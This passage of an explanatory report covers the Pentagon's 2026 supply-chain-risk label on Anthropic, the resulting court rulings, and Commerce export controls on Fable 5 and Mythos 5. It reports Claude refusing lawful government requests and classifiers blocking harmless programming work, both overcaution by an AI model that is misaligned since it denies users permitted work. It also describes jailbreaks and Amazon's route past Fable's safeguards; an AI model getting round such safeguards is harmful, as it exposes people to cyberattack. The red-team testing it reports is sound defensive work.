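On 5 or 6 March (the San Francisco court and Anthropic give different dates), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. Officials had to write the ban into all current and future contracts, and contractors had to comply by the same deadline. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that removal was to happen "as soon as practical", with 180 days as the outer limit.

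The Pentagon had to replace a tool it used for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members had no clear guidance on what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

Suppose a software company spends $1 million a year on Claude. It spends $200,000 of this on Claude for a program that helps Air Force analysts sort missile warnings, and $100,000 on Claude for a chatbot that handles room bookings on military bases. It sells both products to the Pentagon. The other $700,000 is for using Claude in products for airlines and in the company's own payroll and marketing work.

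The missile-warning program is part of a national security system, so both statutes cover it, and the company has to remove Claude by early September. The booking chatbot has nothing to do with intelligence, command or weapons, so Section 3252 would not cover it, but Section 4713 would because it also covers ordinary information technology.

Neither statute covers the company's work for airlines or its payroll. The government told the appeals court that contractors may not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts", so the company could keep using Claude for its other work. On that reading, Anthropic loses $300,000 a year from the company.

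But Hegseth's post of 27 February, read literally, prohibited the entire $1 million. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to go that far, yet by late August he had not withdrawn the order. The company's lawyers would also know that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could quietly pass over one that kept buying Claude. Running two sets of AI tools and making sure that no engineer uses the wrong one on a military project also costs money. The company might well decide to drop Claude altogether. Several law firms warned clients that defense contractors might be wise to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

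### Estimates of the commercial damage

The contract was a small loss. Spread evenly over two years, its $200 million was well under 1% of what Anthropic was earning by the first half of 2026. The company was much more worried about its other customers.

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-connected clients. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". It said more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns about working with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. According to PPC Land, the judge found in March that three deals had fallen through soon after the blacklisting and that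 other potential partners had delayed talks.

Anthropic made its estimate of billions while trying to convince a judge that it faced serious harm. The company also based it on the full ban, including Hegseth's order to contractors, which the judge blocked on 26 March. Anthropic's revenue still grew about fourteenfold in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. It might have grown faster without the label, but nobody outside the company has published an estimate of how much faster.

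## The two court cases over the label

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026, five days after it received notice of the designation. Hegseth had made the finding under two statutes, and a supplier has to challenge each in a different court. The company won in San Francisco and lost in Washington.

Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a supplier excluded under Section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. No other court may review the exclusion. Section 3252 names no special court, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in the federal trial court in San Francisco. There it could also contest Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company.

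### The first injunction

The San Francisco case went to Judge Rita Lin. At a hearing in late March, government lawyer Eric Hamilton told her the government feared that Anthropic would go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

Lin ruled on 26 March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she described a public debate over whether Anthropic or the Pentagon should decide what Claude is safe to do. She did not have to settle that debate because the government had gone far beyond dropping a supplier. Trump's directive would have stopped even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. A law firm's update, published by the legal publisher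 Chambers, quoted her description of the directive as "a permanent debarment" with no process before or after.

The preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case, restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before Trump and Hegseth posted their orders. It left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

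### Lin's finding of retaliation

The two sides agreed that Lin could make her final decision on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the 30 July hearing for the legal site Lawfare. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in a 59-page decision.

That was about three weeks after Anthropic appointed Cuéllar, but he arrived too late to affect the outcome. Lin had already heard the arguments, and Anthropic had filed its last scheduled brief in the Washington case the day before the announcement.

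To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect, but argued that a quarrel over contract terms involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed, citing a Supreme Court case in which bargaining between a union and a state raised matters of great public concern. She thought Anthropic's public arguments about how far the government should go in using AI plainly qualified as protected speech.

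The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied mainly on what officials had written as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". In the memo that justified the label, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk it posed had grown.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin thought it had failed. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for about two years while giving the company high security clearances, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also said that the Pentagon feared tampering regardless of what its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the label by accepting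 the terms.

The government reasonably asked why officials would have kept negotiating after Amodei's public refusal if they were angry about speech. Lin concluded that Michael was trying to close a deal while his superiors made a public example of the company. Her explanation fits the dates, but it is an inference about motive that she drew without hearing witnesses. Judges may decide a case this way only if no reasonable factfinder could see it differently. However, the government had agreed to a decision on the written record, which makes it harder for it to complain.

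Courts give the government more freedom to act on the speech of its own employees and contractors than on the public's speech. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because barring a company from all federal work and from its private customers goes well beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would win even if it did apply. When she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

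She also had to address a Ninth Circuit decision from earlier in 2026, which had upheld a Trump executive order despite hostile remarks in the talking points released with it. She wrote that the order itself had a legitimate security purpose and no retaliatory language, whereas in Anthropic's case the measures themselves contained the hostile language.

The ruling could matter to other suppliers. In *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Metz reported Anthropic's argument that the principles at stake affect every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes.

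### What the Pentagon got wrong under Section 3252

Lin's second main conclusion was that Section 3252 did not cover Anthropic. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. She read this as aimed at covert acts, which are quite different from a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. She found support in the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions, which described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

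At a hearing before Lin, government lawyers had argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin answered that this is true of every such model, that many software vendors could slip something unwanted into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in its public disagreement.

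The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but the letters did not discuss any milder measures. The Pentagon's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael did it instead, although he was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He said a reorganization had given his office the job, but the Pentagon had not shown that it had changed the regulation.

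The government called these errors harmless. Lin thought a proper process might have changed the result, because Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, was based on a misunderstanding the company could have corrected if asked.

This was also central to her ruling on due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had decided a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". It held that the government must ordinarily warn a company before applying such a label, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Lin saw no reason to give an American company less protection, and no emergency that justified skipping these steps.

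Finally, she found that the official reasons looked like a pretext. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In a sworn statement on 17 March, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In another statement a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates.

Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not developed the argument enough. She also ruled for five agencies on one claim, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the evidence did not show that their steps against Claude were final.

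### Why was the government still working with Anthropic?

Lin gave considerable weight to the government's wish to keep using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, and Michael had later sent a message saying that a deal was very close. She thought neither was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

The later evidence concerned Anthropic's model Mythos. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, an effort to use Mythos to defend computer systems. It had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. Lin cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon,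 so part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while another part was removing Claude.

The government offered no evidence to explain this. It is strong evidence against the claim that officials thought Anthropic was an enemy, but a government may use a tool from a supplier it distrusts if no other tool is as good. Finding security holes is also different from helping to choose targets, and events in April cannot directly show what Hegseth believed on 3 March. The White House may simply have disagreed with him.

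In a response published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, senior fellow Joel Thayer agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end a court's review. But he thought she had given too little weight to what the Pentagon needs from a supplier on which its missions depend, and that Anthropic could not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should also lose its civilian customers.

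### The Washington case up to the ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. In the order, quoted by the Maryland radio station WFMD, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon gets AI during "an active military conflict".

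The conflict was with Iran, and the military was using Claude to fight it. The Washington Examiner reported in March that US forces relied heavily on Anthropic for targeting, mainly through Maven, a Palantir software system. The judges were right that a court should hesitate to interfere with the military's supply of AI during a war. But the Pentagon was disrupting that supply itself, and Anthropic had offered to help with a transition.

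The order did not settle who was right, but the judges agreed to hear the case quickly, and the same three heard the arguments on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted whether they could second-guess Hegseth. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said of the model. Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

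The judges then asked for more briefs. In early June, Anthropic told them that the Pentagon had ruled on its request to reconsider the label. Anthropic filed a second petition, apparently over that decision, and the court joined the two cases, No. 26-1049 and No. 26-1162. After Lin's August ruling, the government told the D.C. Circuit that her ruling concerned a "distinct" action under a different law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

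Anthropic had far more outside support in this court. Its backers included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic theologians. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government.

### The majority opinion

On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, and Rao joined it.

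Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a risk covered by the law. He first noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. It also trains Claude on a written constitution of broader principles, which Amodei has said gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". The contract limits on surveillance and weapons were in addition to this training.

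Katsas then wrote that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". More recently, a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas. He concluded that these events had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

On this account, the danger is more that Anthropic will sell the military a tool that may refuse a lawful order than that it will behave like a foreign spy. Section 4713 leaves more room for this argument than Section 3252 does. It covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. The word "subvert" in Section 3252 suggests hostility, while manipulating a design could, read broadly, describe what every AI developer does when it trains a model.

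The breadth of that reading is also its main weakness. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that training is enough to create a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon could apply the label to any major developer, and its choice would depend largely on which ones it distrusted.

The majority left that choice to Hegseth. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Katsas reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, and that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". The judges therefore needed to find only that the Pentagon had enough support for considering Anthropic dangerous, whether or not they agreed.

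Katsas rejected both constitutional claims. He held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving the company a fair chance to contest it. When an agency cites urgency to skip the usual warning, Section 4713 requires it to hear the supplier as soon as practicable afterward.

On free speech, he held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. This addresses a complaint about Anthropic's politics better than it addresses the one that persuaded Lin, who was mostly concerned with the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations.

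### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. (The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that the company did meet it, but this must be a mistake, since that was the majority's position.) If she is right, the exclusion fails under the statute, and a court need not decide the constitutional questions. Deference to the secretary wouldn't change this, because he has discretion only over how to respond to risks the statute covers.

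The text supports her conclusion well. In the definition, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which both describe bad faith. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. Read that way, "manipulate" covers underhand acts, such as secretly altering a model, but not training a model according to published principles and telling the customer which uses the contract forbids.

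The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" and put "maliciously" before only one item on the list, when it could have required bad intent for all of them. Also, a model that refuses an order in combat is just as useless even if its maker meant well.

Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted. Joe Biden appointed Lin. But George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, so the disagreement among the four judges doesn't simply follow party lines.

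### Where the two courts disagree

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the statutes. Only Lin, not the D.C. Circuit, had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary". The regulation requiring an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence applies only to Section 3252. Lin also ruled on Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which were much harder to defend. The government had conceded that no statute authorized the ban.

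But the courts disagreed about the same events on three points, the most important being motive. Lin found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while Katsas found that it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel, so he probably did not have a different motive for each. Lin's finding seems better supported, because Michael listed the company's conduct in the press among his reasons. A defender of the majority could answer that the refusal came first and would have been enough on its own.

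Katsas and Lin also interpreted the overseas operation differently. Katsas described a dispute that left the Pentagon uncertain. Lin saw no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use its executive had questioned, and considered it undisputed that Amodei had reassured the Pentagon before the designation. If Lin was right, the Pentagon could have had little uncertainty left about that operation, though a commander might still have worried about the next one.

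The third disagreement is over Claude's refusals. Lin gave little weight to the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which involved the ordinary commercial model. Katsas treated such refusals as evidence of what might happen in a war. These refusals are evidence that Claude can refuse lawful work, but weak evidence of how the version Anthropic had adapted for the military would behave.

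The judges' disagreement over due process is mostly legal. Both knew that Anthropic had received no formal warning before the designation. Katsas accepted a hearing afterward, while Lin thought only a real emergency could justify delaying the hearing.

Neither court had a clear precedent on how far to defer to the government. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the Supreme Court has deferred heavily to presidents on national security in some cases and rejected agencies' invented reasons in others. The Court has not said which approach applies when officials cite national security to punish a company and their reasons look invented. The journal suggested that courts should defer to a judgment that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, but not to a penalty for public advocacy.

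### What each ruling changed

The March injunction made nearly all the practical difference. Since then, Anthropic has had access to the civilian market, but its access to the Pentagon's market has ended or is ending.

| Stage | The Pentagon | Its contractors | Civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March, before any ruling | Removing Claude within 180 days | Barred from all business with Anthropic by Hegseth's post | Barred from using Claude by Trump's order |
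| 26 March: Lin's preliminary injunction | Can still exclude Claude under Section 4713 | Barred from using Claude on Pentagon contracts, free to use it elsewhere | Free to use Claude |
| 8 April: D.C. Circuit refuses a stay | No change | No change | No change |
| 27 August: Lin's final ruling | Section 3252 label unlawful, Section 4713 label still in force | No change | No change, but Lin makes the protection permanent |
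| 25 September: D.C. Circuit's final ruling | Section 4713 label upheld | No change | No change |

"Free" here means only that no order prevents an agency from buying Claude. Lin did not require any agency to buy it, and an official who remembers Trump's post may prefer not to.

Section 4713 covers nearly all the Pentagon's information technology, so striking down the narrower Section 3252 label did not reopen any part of the department to Anthropic. In the San Francisco case, the company gained access to the civilian agencies and to its contractors' other business, along with a judge's finding that the government had acted illegally. That finding may help a good deal when Anthropic has to explain the label to a foreign government or a bank.

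### Appeals since September

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary and others "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the warning Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and earlier cases. The Pentagon declined to comment.

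The words "and others" in that complaint matter because the head of any executive agency can use Section 4713. The health secretary, for example, could now cite the ruling to exclude a supplier of hospital software. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported Anthropic's warning that American firms risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic, called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) because it widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

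The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases is a small sample, and appeals courts rarely rehear cases, but Anthropic has a better chance than most because a Republican appointee dissented and a trial court reached the opposite conclusion about motive. The Hesai decision also helps, since the same court had insisted on advance warning only five weeks before it excused the lack of one in Anthropic's case.

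If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally set aside the September ruling while it does so. The label would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it. If the court refuses, Anthropic will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

In the San Francisco case, the Ninth Circuit appeal was on hold only until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it has now done. But that appeal concerned the temporary injunction, which Lin has since replaced with a final decision. The government would need to file a new appeal to overturn that decision. Fortune (2026) reported the day after her ruling that the government was expected to fight it, but it is unclear whether the government has filed the new appeal.

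It is also unclear whether the Pentagon has removed Claude from its systems. Trump's six-month phase-out ended on 27 August, the day Lin ruled, and the Pentagon's own 180-day period ended in early September. The Clearinghouse says that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing the model in the spring, but government lawyers were still telling Lin in the summer that Anthropic had not lost its federal contracts. The Pentagon had also left itself free to miss its deadline, because Section 4713 allows it to exclude a supplier but does not require it to.

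## The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, while the D.C. Circuit was still considering the Pentagon's label, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for every customer in the world, three days after their release. The directive relied on trade law, whereas the Pentagon's label relied on procurement law. Anthropic had sued the Pentagon within days, but it negotiated with Commerce, and Fable was back on sale in under three weeks.

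### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of its Project Glasswing partners. It made Fable 5 available to everyone, and in the launch post described it as more capable than anything it had made generally available before.

So only the safeguards kept an ordinary Fable customer from using Mythos's hacking skills. Anthropic had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and had added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like part of an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be well short of anything dangerous.

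A jailbreak is a trick for getting past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a particular behavior, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of behaviors. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at the launch that somebody would probably find one eventually.

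### Distrust before the launch

On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Officials told Anthropic that its new release would be the first test of the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

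Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that the administration approved 111 organizations for access and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls over this, though a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the telecoms company without any such threat.

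Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The later events at Amazon therefore look more like the trigger for the directive than its whole cause.

### From Amazon's discovery to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable that week. They found a way to get the model to do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

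That version comes from people familiar with Amazon, who had some reason to make the complaint sound accidental. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that officials asked the NSA to help review the problem, and that the agency replied that it was indeed possible to remove Fable's safeguards.

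An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw anything, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

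Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times, adds that he gave no basis for the restrictions. He did warn of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters, but he did not give evidence of that risk.

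The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, because the country a user logs in from does not establish it. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### How the law can treat a conversation as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export civilian technology that could help a foreign military or its intelligence services. It also allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules.

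Lutnick's directive was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The company has to obey immediately. This is much faster than making a new rule, which usually means publishing a draft and waiting for comments.

The rules also cover some transfers within the United States. When someone there releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export.

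Under the directive, Anthropic needed a licence before it could, for example, let an Indian engineer on a temporary visa copy the weights of Fable 5 at its San Francisco office. The law treats this as an export to India, even if the weights never leave California. Anthropic did not need a licence for an Indian citizen with a green card, because the rules do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign nationals.

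If the engineer has no access to the weights and only types questions into Fable, as a customer would, the model stays on a server and she receives text. The directive barred this too, but it is much less clear that the law does.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is difficult to treat access to the model as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sees none of its weights or code.

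Commerce could answer that access amounts to a release because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But in a similar case, the rules do not treat sharing a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

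The part of the rules that Lutnick cited is also an odd fit, because it concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the directive covered foreigners of every nationality. The government could reasonably say that a Chinese intelligence officer can log in from anywhere under a false name, but that is a better reason to check users than to cut off all foreigners, including Canadians.

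Lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems were. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal basis "plausible", and better than the basis for the Pentagon's label. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "very shaky". Their views may be closer than they sound, because Rozenshtein's confidence applies mainly to the weights. He thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. He also pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law was enough.

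Rozenshtein suggested that Commerce might also rely on the rules' broad definition of technology, which could cover some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a hacking tool. But the directive restricted the models themselves and did not mention any particular kind of answer.

No court has settled the question. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, but the Commerce Department withdrew the directive a week later, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide.

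### Why lawyers called it a first

Before June, export law had affected AI almost entirely through controls on chips. BIS had used "is informed" letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled the weights of some models, but the Trump administration dropped it. Rozenshtein concluded that nobody had enforced export controls to decide who could use an AI model before.

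This model was also already on sale, and Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The directive applied to their everyday use of it, not to a planned shipment. For that reason, Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the directive an unprecedented use of export law.

### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides agree that Amazon found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. They disagree about most of the rest and gave Axios and Fox Business conflicting accounts, nearly always anonymously.

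| | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Anthropic failed to honor the executive order | The government had tested Fable and approved its release |
| What the jailbreak unlocked | The full hacking abilities of Mythos | A few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find |
| The warning | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to act | Officials gave 90 minutes' notice and no details |
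| The response | Anthropic brushed the problem off | Anthropic never refused to fix it |
| Reaching Amodei | Anthropic claimed he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |

David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post but still advised Trump, gave the administration's case under his own name in a post on X, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He said he had spoken to people inside and outside the government. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to unlock what amounted to a cyber weapon, and the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

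Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth made the denial less believable by celebrating the directive as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. But Hegseth did not issue the directive, and Commerce lifted it within weeks, while the label he had put on Anthropic stayed in force.

Another worry was that China would copy the model through distillation, a risk mentioned in Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. This worry would help explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. A fear that Anthropic was choosing those partners carelessly would be a more obvious reason to withdraw Mythos from them than a flaw in Fable's safeguards.

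Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had seen a report that it believed led to the order, and considered the findings ordinary defensive work. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the research.

Anthropic later published tests in which several less capable models found the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could use one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including one of its own small models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If these results are right, keeping Fable away from China would not have denied China this particular ability.

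Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the NSA has not published its own findings. Still, the end of the dispute supports Anthropic's description of the problem. Commerce let Fable return after Anthropic blocked the technique that Amazon reported. If officials had still believed that Mythos's full capabilities were easy to access, a fix for one technique should not have reassured them much.

The officials have a better case about how Anthropic reacted. Within about a day, they had heard from several companies and the NSA, and Anthropic told them the problem was not real. Anthropic then publicly dismissed the report and asked for support from an expert whom, according to Axios, the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". One source familiar with the administration's thinking said the two sides "just speak in different languages". A company can try to solve that problem by hiring, and Anthropic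 appointed Cuéllar seven weeks later.

### The talks and Trump's remark

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. That day more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's team was due to meet Commerce officials on Monday, with further meetings planned with the CIA and Trump's science adviser. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan.

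On Wednesday Amodei and Trump attended the same round table at the G7 summit in Évian, France. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore the models and decide how to judge future jailbreaks.

Axios (2026) published an interview with Trump on 19 June. Asked whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He came away from the summit thinking Amodei was "nice" and "smart", and said Amodei had responded quickly and responsibly. He did not want to shut Anthropic down, because the United States was ahead of China in AI and "the good far outweighs the bad". But he would not rule out using the Defense Production Act against the company, saying, "I have the power to use a lot of things."

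Reports of a deal came out before the interview, and engineers were working on the safeguards throughout, so the timing alone doesn't show that a pleasant meeting solved the problem. The remark also had no legal effect, and both models stayed offline for another week.

### The partial clearance and the withdrawal

Commerce eased the controls on Mythos 5 first. In a 26 June letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, but kept the right to change the list at any time. He also dropped the requirement for Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the engineer in San Francisco could use Mythos 5 again. She still could not use Fable 5, although it runs on the same underlying model and has more safeguards.

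On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. His letter went to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 more slowly, to a set of US organizations, and kept consulting the government about other partners, though it no longer needed a licence for them.

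Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the original safeguards, it is hard to see why Commerce needed to remove the model in an evening.

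Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

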